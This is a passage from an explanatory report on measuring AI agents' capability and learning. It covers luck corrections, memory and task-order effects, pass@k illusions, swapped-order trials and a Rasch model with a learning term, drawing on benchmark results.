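The process score may be useful even if it fails that test. Developers can use it to identify agents that waste tokens, skip checks or rely on trial and error, which matters when a mistake is serious or hard to undo. They could also use it to choose which successful runs to train a model on. "Untidy" would then be a more accurate label than "lucky" for the runs that score poorly.

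### Why the poker method is hard to copy

An exact correction for luck is possible in poker because the evaluator knows the probability of each card and can value the position that follows. The cards are also outside the players' control. In a coding run, most of the chance comes from the words the agent's own model picks, so a wrong turn may be an unlucky pick or what the agent does nine times out of ten, and one record doesn't show which.

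A developer with full access to the model could record the probability of every pick. Valuing a half-finished repair is harder, because an evaluator would need to know how likely the agent is to solve the task from that point. The evaluator could copy the files and the agent's history, then let the agent finish from there many times, but this would usually take more compute than repeating the whole task. Training a program to predict success from partial runs would take less. A poor prediction would not bias the result if the probabilities were right, but it would remove little of the noise.

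The amount of variance that remains depends on the correlation *r* between the correction and the actual results. Kim and Sandholm give the standard formula, in which an optimally scaled correction leaves a fraction 1 − *r*² of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 would remove only a quarter of the variance. A 54-fold reduction like the one in poker would need a correlation of about 0.99.

Some chance events in agent benchmarks are easier to correct for. If software simulates a customer and chooses each request with a known probability, an evaluator could estimate in advance how much each request helps or hinders an agent. An evaluator can also correct for the random choice of tasks from a larger pool, much as ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. If earlier agents solved 50% of the pool but 56% of the tasks drawn for a new test, the evaluator would lower a new agent's score from 60%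 to 54%.

As in poker, this adjustment is right on average if the draw is random and the evaluator fixes the difficulty estimates beforehand. It reduces the noise only if roughly the same tasks are hard for the new agent as for the earlier agents.

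## Whether AI agents improve with experience

The learning-curve skill score gives more than half its weight to a link between experience and later success. That link can only show learning if the trials change the player, and most benchmark runs leave an agent unchanged. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and each run starts with an empty record. An agent may discover during a run that a project's tests need a particular library, but the evaluator erases that discovery before the next run. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) points out that traditional benchmarks assume no learning happens during the test.

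An agent tested in this way is a *frozen agent*. It can't learn from its earlier runs, so they don't count as experience. Under constant conditions, its hundredth run at a task has the same chance of success as its first, so its true learning curve is flat. Frozen agents are useful for measuring capability because the formulas for averaging repeated runs assume that all runs of a task are interchangeable.

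An agent's score can change between tests even when the agent does not. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested an unchanged DeepSeek V4 Pro agent on the same 40 coding tasks. With three different seeds, its score shifted by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points, a difference of two to five tasks. If the researchers had given the agent a memory between tests, they could have mistaken an upward shift of that size for learning.

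### Four kinds of experience

Whether an agent remains the same agent as it gains experience depends on how the agent is defined. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the whole system, including its learning mechanism. Under that definition, an agent can change its memory or even its weights and remain the same agent, as long as its learning rule stays fixed during the trial.

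The simplest kind of experience is a record of earlier attempts in the *context*, the text that a model reads before it chooses an action. The weights don't change, and deleting the record returns the agent to its starting state, so it is clearly still the same agent. But the context has a size limit, so long records eventually have to be cut or summarised.

A written memory lasts longer because the scaffold saves notes, lessons or scripts and supplies them to the model in later tasks. If the system writes its own memory, it is still the same agent. If a developer edits the notes between tasks, the score partly measures the developer's work. The method introduced in *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. One agent plays a game, and another then rewrites the player's instructions, settings and some of its code. The player changes after every game, but the two agents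 together remain the same learning system.

Further training changes the model's weights. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) trains a small add-on to the model during a run, on text from that run, and raises success on simulated household tasks by up to 5.0 points. The system is still the same agent, because its own experience drives the training under a fixed rule. Replacing the weights with others trained elsewhere is different, because any later improvement could come from the new weights instead of the agent's experience in its tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a nine-hour competition entry that made such a switch after six hours of playing games.

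Successive model versions, such as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, are different agents. A higher score for the new version shows that the developer built a better model, not that the old one learned from experience. Mixing models in one record can also hide any learning behind the differences between them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), seven models wrote updates to each agent's scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the model that wrote the updates changed an agent's score by at most 5.0 points, while two of the agents' underlying models differed by 53.5 points.

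### Games with hidden rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with rules that agents have to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about offices. Each agent played 15 of the games five times in a row and the other five, which are harder, ten times. The researchers repeated every sequence three times, clearing the agent's memory before each.

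They measured learning as the average score in the last few runs minus the average in the first few, using two runs at each end for the shorter sequences and three for the longer ones. With a coding scaffold that let agents keep files, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points, GPT-6 Astra 23.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max 25.2. There was no version of this scaffold without memory, but the researchers did run a no-memory control with simpler scaffolds:

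| Model | What carries over between runs | Average score | Gain from first to last runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Full record of earlier runs | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Written lessons | 40.4 | +14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | EvoTest's rewritten instructions | 48.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full record of earlier runs | 48.2 | +11.4 |
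| Claude Opus 5 | Written lessons | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | EvoTest's rewritten instructions | 51.3 | +9.4 |

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 gain almost the same amount from a full record, 16.6 and 16.5 points, after subtracting each model's change without memory. Before that subtraction, Kimi K3 appears to learn more. Without memory, Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1 points, either by chance or because later versions of some games were harder, and it presumably faced the same problem when it had a full record.

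An agent's gain from its first runs to its last can be misleading on its own. EvoTest with Kimi K3 had almost no gain, yet its average score was 16 points above the frozen agent's. Fast learning would explain part of this, because an agent that learns a rule in its first run already benefits in its second, which counts among the first runs. But even if all the learning happened in the first run, a 16-point advantage in the average would imply a gain of about 8 points. EvoTest's scaffold may therefore have made Kimi K3 play better from the start, without any learning.

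### Streams of related tasks

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark uses different tasks that share something an agent can learn. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the tables contain should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

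Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per domain, sometimes with the tasks in a different order. They also ran a no-memory version of the same system on every task, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory)/(maximum score − score without memory)

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Both versions face the same tasks, so task difficulty affects both scores. The formula measures the benefit of memory over the whole stream, so a system can get a high gain from one useful discovery near the beginning.

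The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4% (± 3.6 points). It learned most clearly in sales forecasting and mapping radio channels, and hardly at all in poker, coding or analyzing disease studies. Much of the gain in the database domain came from the no-memory version scoring zero on many questions.

The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full history produced a larger gain than the 18.2% from a notepad that the model maintained itself. But with GPT-5.4, a system that extracts and retrieves memories had a gain of 20.2%, almost the same as the full history's 20.1%. These models are several months old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current agents.

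An agent with memory may also outperform a no-memory control because any extra text or computation would have helped. *AhaBench* (2026) therefore compares extracted rules with irrelevant and shuffled text of the same length. Researchers can also alter a memory to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. When *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) did this, agents relied on full records of past runs but often ignored or misread condensed summaries.

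### The levels of ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests learning within a single game. Each game is a series of puzzles on a coloured grid, and the agent gets no instructions or stated goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human action count to the agent's, up to a cap, so an agent that takes 20 actions where a good human player took 10 gets 25%.

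In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% when the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The score was 98.6% with the same reasoning setting and a scaffold that also preserved the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed long histories.

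Memory matters in both experiments, but they compare less memory with more, so they don't show how the agents would do with none. Preserved reasoning also saves a model from working out the same plan again before every move, which would help even if the model learned nothing from earlier levels.

It is also hard to draw a learning curve across attempts. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), an agent can restart its current level but can't replay one it has completed. Levels get harder as the game goes on, so an agent with steady scores may be learning fast enough to keep up. An evaluator could test this by comparing an agent whose memory is cleared at the start of every level with one that keeps its memory.

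### Remembering the answer

When the task never changes, an agent can improve by memorising a solution. A benchmark by He et al. uses six text adventures, including *Zork1*. The agent plays the same game repeatedly, with up to 110 moves each time. A method called EvoTest did 38% better than the best method that only rewrites instructions. It won two of the games, and no other method tested won any.

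Every game restarts from the same position, so He and colleagues attribute any improvement to the agent's learning. But EvoTest saves actions that raised the score and suggests them again when the agent reaches the same situation. An agent could therefore win by collecting correct commands, without understanding anything that would help in another game. The games are also public, so a model may have read solutions to them during training.

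The control is to change the visible details but keep the underlying rule. Li and colleagues did this in some of their games, giving agents new characters, objects or layouts in each of ten runs. The table shows the average improvement per run, in points, for seven models using the same scaffold.

| Model | Same details every run | New details every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
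| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improves fastest when the details stay the same but ranks sixth when they change, while Qwen 3.8 Max goes from last to first. Each game has three sequences, so small differences between models could be noise. In the office game, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

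Changing a task's details rules out a memorised answer, but success on the changed task doesn't show that the learning extends to other kinds of task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate tests for repeating a task, solving a new version of it and applying the same idea to a different task.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

For a frozen agent with a 30% chance of success on each run, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) rises from 30% for one run to 51% for two and 83% for five. The agent is no better on its fifth run than on its first, even though the rise looks like a learning curve on a chart.

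The effect is large in Li and colleagues' games, where Kimi K3 without memory averaged 31.9 points over all its runs but 54.7 over the best run in each sequence. The same problem affects their comparison with people. The top human players averaged 84.3, above the best agent's 81.8, but for each game the researchers picked the person with the highest single score from 21 to 30 participants.

The control is an agent without memory that gets the same number of attempts. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites results from MemGUI-Bench, where retries alone raised one agent's success rate by 14.9 points. Another agent lost 20.0 points when the researchers removed its long-term memory but still allowed three attempts, so its memory provided a benefit that retries couldn't.

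Evaluators can also avoid the problem by scoring every attempt. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) reports average success over all five passes through its tasks. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) instead separates practice from testing, allowing up to three practice attempts at each level before one scored attempt.

Stopping after a success creates the opposite illusion, that the agent is getting worse. For example, a frozen agent might have an 85% chance of solving each task in the easy half of a test and a 15% chance in the hard half. If it retries only the tasks it has failed, it will on average solve 50% of tasks on the first attempt, 26% of the remaining tasks on the second, and 17% of those left on the third. The agent's ability stays the same, but the rate falls because the easy tasks drop out faster, much as weaker players drop out of the game records. To measure how the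 success rate changes by attempt, evaluators therefore need to keep every task in the test, including those the agent has already solved.

### Meeting easier tasks later

An agent that cannot learn will still succeed more often over time if its tasks get easier. Real benchmarks can have strong trends in difficulty. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tracked a no-memory agent through web-browsing tasks in their usual order. On two of the three charts they published, success started at around 75% and later fell below 40%, because the easier tasks came first. If the tasks had been in reverse order, the same agent would have appeared to learn rapidly.

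Comparing the learning agent with a frozen one on the same tasks removes the effect of difficulty. But the order of the tasks can affect how much an agent learns. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, a memory system called ReasoningBank raised average success by 1.5 points in the usual order, a difference that could easily be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same system did 4.5 points worse than the frozen agent.

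Testing an agent on tasks in one order can't show whether its memory would help someone who brings them in a different order, so evaluators need several random orders as well as the frozen control. Part of the problem was that the agent wrote itself bad advice, such as to use a programming interface when it could only use a web browser. Better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

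### When luck enters the memory

An agent with a memory can turn a lucky success or an unlucky failure into a lasting rule, while neither affects a frozen agent's next run. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools in 256 invented work tasks. The models could see that one tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Each model first wrote a lesson from an earlier run in which the better tool had failed by chance. With that lesson in memory, a new session of the same model chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant fact.

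The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, switching tools isn't clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could mean that the tool has broken. The effect was clear in six models and at most small in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5. The experiment tested one lesson and one choice at a time, so it doesn't show how often such errors build up in real agents.

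Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of early luck can accumulate. Adding a memory increased the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with the ReasoningBank memory.

If agents learn from experience, a lasting difference in their performance doesn't necessarily reflect skill. Two agents could start with the same capability and end up with lasting differences because one had better luck in its first few tasks. Running more tasks in the same stream won't reveal this, since they all follow the same lucky or unlucky start. The evaluator has to repeat the whole stream several times, clearing the memory before each run, which makes learning agents much more expensive to test than frozen ones.

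## Applying the skill score to AI agents

An evaluator might hope to use the learning-curve skill score to tell capable agents from lucky ones. Banerjee and colleagues designed it for games and did not propose this use. It would work only if four premises were true:

1. A score that rates a game can also rate an agent.
2. Capability shows itself as improvement with experience.
3. Early and late trials are equally hard.
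4. There are enough agents and trials to estimate the regression.

### Rating a benchmark or rating an agent

The regression pools all 5,267 chess players in the data, so it gives chess a score of 1.00 but doesn't score individual players. If an evaluator replaces the players with agents, the score describes the benchmark, because it measures how well past success and experience predict later success among those agents. That might interest someone who maintains the benchmark, but it can't help anyone choose between two of the agents.

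An evaluator could instead run many copies of one agent on the same tasks and treat each copy as a player. Copies of a frozen agent are equally capable, so the ones that did well in the first half have no advantage in the second. All three t-statistics then contain only noise, and the expected score is about 0.10, the same as for coin tosses. An agent that solves 90% of the tasks would score no higher than one that solves 10%. Copies that keep a memory could score higher, but partly because a lucky start can leave one copy with better notes than another.

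The premise therefore holds only for questions about the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues similarly argue that reliability depends on what the evaluator wants to compare as well as on the benchmark. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is useful information for someone choosing a complete agent, but a source of error for someone ranking models. To rate an agent, an evaluator needs a quantity specific to that agent, such as its success rate or rate of improvement.

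### Capable agents that don't improve

In a game that people learn by playing, good players must have improved at some point, though perhaps before the records began. An AI agent gets most of its ability from training that ends before its first trial, and a frozen agent doesn't improve after that.

Suppose a group of frozen agents has capabilities ranging from 10% to 90%, and some have had more runs than others for reasons unrelated to how good they are. Their first-half results predict their second-half results so well that persistence earns full credit. Experience has no effect, so each of the two experience terms earns an average credit of 0.10 by chance. The expected score is:

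(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.10 + 0.10)/7 ≈ 0.36

Teen Patti scored 0.43, and about four in five such groups of agents would score lower. The benchmark would then seem to involve less skill than a card game in which Banerjee and colleagues found no strategic learning, even though the differences between the agents are large and lasting. Better agents wouldn't raise the score, because four-sevenths of the weight goes to first-half experience. For frozen agents, an evaluator should drop the experience terms and measure persistence directly.

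The premise can also fail for agents that do learn. A weak agent might improve from 20% to 50% during a trial while a strong one goes from 94% to 95%. The weak agent's learning curve is much steeper because the strong agent has little room to improve, but the strong agent is still far more capable.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EvaLearn*, gave nine language models sequences of seven related problems, with feedback on their earlier answers. They fitted a line to each model's accuracy at each position in the sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest line, at about 2.1 points per problem. They also tested the models on the same problems without any experience:

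| Model | Accuracy without experience | Accuracy with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 35.6% | +7.2 |
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 64.8% | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 46.4% | −9.3 |

o3-mini was much more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gained more from feedback, although its line was less steep. Dou and colleagues suggest that models with a low starting accuracy can improve quickly at first because they have easy gains left to make. All these models are now old, but the results show that the slope of a learning curve, the benefit of experience and capability can rank the same models differently.

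Even a comparison of two agents' learning rates depends on the scale. Suppose one agent improves from 20% to 40% and another from 90% to 97%. The first gains more percentage points (20 versus 7), but the second gains more in log-odds, the scale that item response models use (1.28 versus 0.98). On the skill score's bell-curve scale, the gains are almost equal, at 0.59 for the first agent and 0.60 for the second.

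### Later tasks that are easier

The third premise, that early and late trials are equally hard, is more plausible for card games than for benchmarks, because a card game's rules stay the same from month to month. Even then, the premise holds only if the opposition doesn't change. If a benchmark's later tasks are easier than its earlier ones, an agent's scores can rise even though it hasn't learned anything.

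An evaluator can correct for this by swapping the order. Suppose an agent with a memory attempts task set A and then set B, while an identical copy, also starting with an empty memory, attempts B and then A:

| Order | First set | Second set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 40% | B: 65% | +25 points |
| B, then A | B: 60% | A: 45% | −15 points |

The agent seems to improve by 25 points when it attempts set A before set B, and to get worse by 15 when the order is reversed. The evaluator can separate learning from task difficulty by comparing success on the same set in each position. Success on A is 40% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, and success on B is 60% and 65%, so experience adds 5 points. B is 20 points easier than A in either position. The rise of 25 points is therefore 20 points from easier tasks plus 5 from learning, and the fall of 15 is 20 points lost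 to harder tasks, offset by 5 gained from learning.

A gain of 5 points is hard to detect. With 100 tasks in each set, its standard error would be about 4.9 points if all the results were independent. Using the same tasks in both orders removes the variation between tasks, which lowers the standard error to about 3.5 points if half the variance is between runs. The evaluator would then need about four repeats of each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, or more if a lucky start can affect all later results.

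The order of tasks may also affect how much agents gain from experience. *Evo-Memory* (2025) tested agents on text simulations of household tasks and science experiments. One memory method averaged 57% success when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard ones did. Ye and colleagues suspect that web tasks favor the opposite order, from easy to hard. Their agents did better in the usual order, which is roughly easy to hard, than in shuffled ones.

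The swapped-order comparison can reveal such a difference because both orders start with an identical agent. The change on each of A and B measures how much experience with the other helps. If the two changes differ, the evaluator should report both instead of their average.

### Few agents, many tasks

Each player is a single data point in the skill score's regression. In the Lichess data, first-half experience had a partial correlation of 0.27 with later results. If the correlation were the same among agents, the regression would need about 55 agents to reach a t-statistic of 2 and about 325 to reach full credit. With an effect as weak as the one in rummy, it would need about 17,000 agents to reach 2. The nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cover only 13 to 34 models each.

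Larger leaderboards contain fewer independent results than entries. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, of which 39 used the same scaffold. Many entries also shared a model with another entry. Agents that share a scaffold or model are likely to have similar results, but the skill score's regression would treat them as separate players.

Most benchmarks also give every agent the same number of tasks. The experience measures are then identical for all agents, so the regression can't estimate the effect of experience, even if every agent learns rapidly. To estimate it, an evaluator would have to give agents different amounts of practice, chosen at random. People on game platforms choose how much to play, so their experience varies, but that choice makes the effect of experience hard to interpret.

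Persistence requires fewer agents. With 20 agents whose experience varies, a partial correlation of 0.78 between the two halves is enough for full credit, which is realistic if the agents differ widely and attempt enough tasks. The results can still be too noisy. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent settings finished in some repeated runs but not in others. If the reliability of one run is *r*, the reliability of an average over *K* runs is:

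*Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

A reliability of 0.5 for a single run, for example, rises to 0.83 for an average of five.

The shortage of agents matters less if the evaluator analyses every task result instead of two averages per agent. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models, 6 scaffolds and 200 or 500 tasks, and left out 40% or 70% of the possible combinations of model and scaffold. The estimated abilities of the remaining agents correlated at 0.99 with their true abilities. The simulated agents didn't learn, but the same approach can work for measuring learning, because the evaluator can tell from an agent's own results whether it improves. The evaluator still can't tell from a few agents how well agents in general learn.

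### A better trial

A fuller version of the swapped-order trial would have four features:

| Feature | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Several agents attempt the same tasks | One agent drawing easier tasks |
| Each agent receives the tasks in several random orders | Mistaking easier tasks for learning |
| The evaluator repeats the whole sequence, clearing the memory each time | Mistaking a lucky start for better learning |
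| Each agent also attempts the tasks without a memory | Mistaking other changes over time for learning |

In a random order, each task is equally likely to come early or late. The evaluator can make the balance exact by also using each order in reverse. A task in position 10 of 100 then also appears in position 91, so every task has the same average position.

A trial with ten agents, 100 tasks and six task orders (three random orders and their reverses) would need 6,000 runs with memory. Adding the same number without memory would bring the total to 12,000. At CWE-bench's average prices per attempt, the trial would cost about $480 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or about $46,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

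Running the tasks in a new order usually improves the estimate more than repeating the same order. For one memory system on simulated household tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from the order of the tasks and 1.1 from the model's random choices. Ten runs in different orders would therefore give a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for ten runs in the same order.

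The runs without memory provide a check, because their average score should barely depend on the order. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which tests a way of speeding up agents by predicting their next steps, accuracy without memory changed by at most 1.6 points across three orders. Some versions with memory varied more, and on some benchmarks the best type of memory changed with the order. The evaluator should run both versions over the same period, so any change in the servers affects them equally.

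Ye and colleagues came close to this design. They tested two memory systems alongside an agent without memory, repeated each experiment three times and tried two shuffled orders. Most of the experiments used one model, so they provide little evidence about which agents learn best.

One example shows why repeating the whole sequence matters. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated distances with a formula. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent saved the formula to its memory. The earlier it saved the formula, the more often it used it in later tasks. The 100 tasks in a sequence are therefore not independent tests of learning.

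### Ability, difficulty and learning in one model

The evaluator can analyse such a trial by adding a learning term to the Rasch model:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *d* + *λn*

As before, *P* is the chance of success and *d* is the task's difficulty, but *θ* is now the agent's ability before any experience. *n* is the number of earlier tasks the agent could have learned from, and *λ* is the gain from each. For an agent without memory, *n* is always 0. Runs without memory help to estimate ability and difficulty, and runs with memory show how much experience adds.

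In the swapped-order example, experience adds about 0.21 to the log-odds of success on either set, and B's difficulty is about 0.81 lower than A's. If each set has 50 tasks, the agent has attempted 50 more tasks at any point in the second set than at the same point in the first, so *λ* is about 0.21/50, or 0.004. Adding agents or tasks makes the estimate of *λ* more precise without pushing it towards a maximum. A negative *λ* would show that the memory does harm, whereas the skill score sets negative effects to zero.

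Education researchers already use models of this kind. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes one that adds the same amount of ability for every earlier attempt, successful or not. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) describes a related model in which all students learn at the same rate. That assumption would be unhelpful for comparing agents, so each agent needs its own *λ*, much as each student has an individual learning rate in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026).

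The education models count only earlier practice of the same skill, and agent evaluators may need to count only earlier tasks that are similar. In *Evo-Memory*, one memory method gave larger gains on benchmarks whose tasks resembled one another. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 for one model and 0.56 for another. For a coding agent, *n* could be the number of earlier tasks from the same project.

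The model would need a few more terms for real trials. One would account for any fixed effect of the memory software, which may include instructions that help even while the memory is empty. Another would let each sequence have its own level of success and rate of improvement, so that the margin of error on *λ* includes the effects of a lucky or unlucky start. The straight line is also only an approximation. It predicts near-certain success after enough tasks, so the estimate shouldn't be used far beyond the number of tasks in the trial.

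### Persistence on fresh tasks

Persistence is the most useful idea to take from game research because it doesn't require agents to learn. A frozen agent doesn't change between tasks, as a person may between games, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. An evaluator can therefore divide the tasks into two random halves, measure how closely the agents' scores in the halves agree, and repeat this with many other random divisions. Close agreement means that the differences between agents don't depend much on which tasks happened to be in the test.

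A stronger test uses tasks that developers have not seen. If an agent was trained on a whole public benchmark, its advantage would appear in both halves and look like capability. That advantage should shrink on private or newly written tasks.

Evaluators can also test whether an agent's performance persists across different kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing the same total number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. A model's special strength on one benchmark then has less influence on the ranking. Someone who needs only a coding agent would have no reason to mix benchmarks this way.

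Persistence doesn't measure how good the agents are. Ten agents with capabilities between 90% and 91% would have almost no persistent differences, even though all are very capable. Evaluators still need to report each agent's success rate and its standard error.

### Agents that keep their memory

Measuring learning matters most for an agent that will work for the same people for a long time. Suppose a frozen agent solves 60% of a company's tasks, while an agent with a memory starts at 50% and has a *λ* of 0.01. The learning agent reaches a 60% success rate after about 40 tasks and 73% after 100. Its total number of solved tasks matches the frozen agent's after a little over 80 tasks. A company with 20 tasks should therefore choose the frozen agent, and one with several hundred should probably choose the learning agent, but a single score that combined ability and learning would not show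 this difference.

The evaluator can also measure the learning agent's capability at a particular stage. For example, they could freeze its memory after 100 tasks, then run it on fresh tasks, starting from that same memory each time. The agent no longer learns between runs, so the usual methods for repeated runs apply.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes close to the long-term setting. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. Later levels build on earlier work, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills. With one chance to revise a failed submission after feedback, the best of 17 configurations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks.

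These totals don't show whether the agent learned. If it had a constant 74.7% chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete all five levels 23.3% of the time and pass about 45% of all levels, close to the actual result. Similar totals could therefore come from an agent that learned nothing, if the levels were equally hard, or from one that learned while the levels got harder.

The benchmark lets an evaluator start an agent at any level with the necessary files. One copy of the agent could work through the first three levels of a task before attempting the fourth, while another started at the fourth with an empty memory. If both copies had the same files, and the comparison included only tasks in which the first copy reached the fourth level, the difference in their success rates would estimate how much the earlier experience helped.
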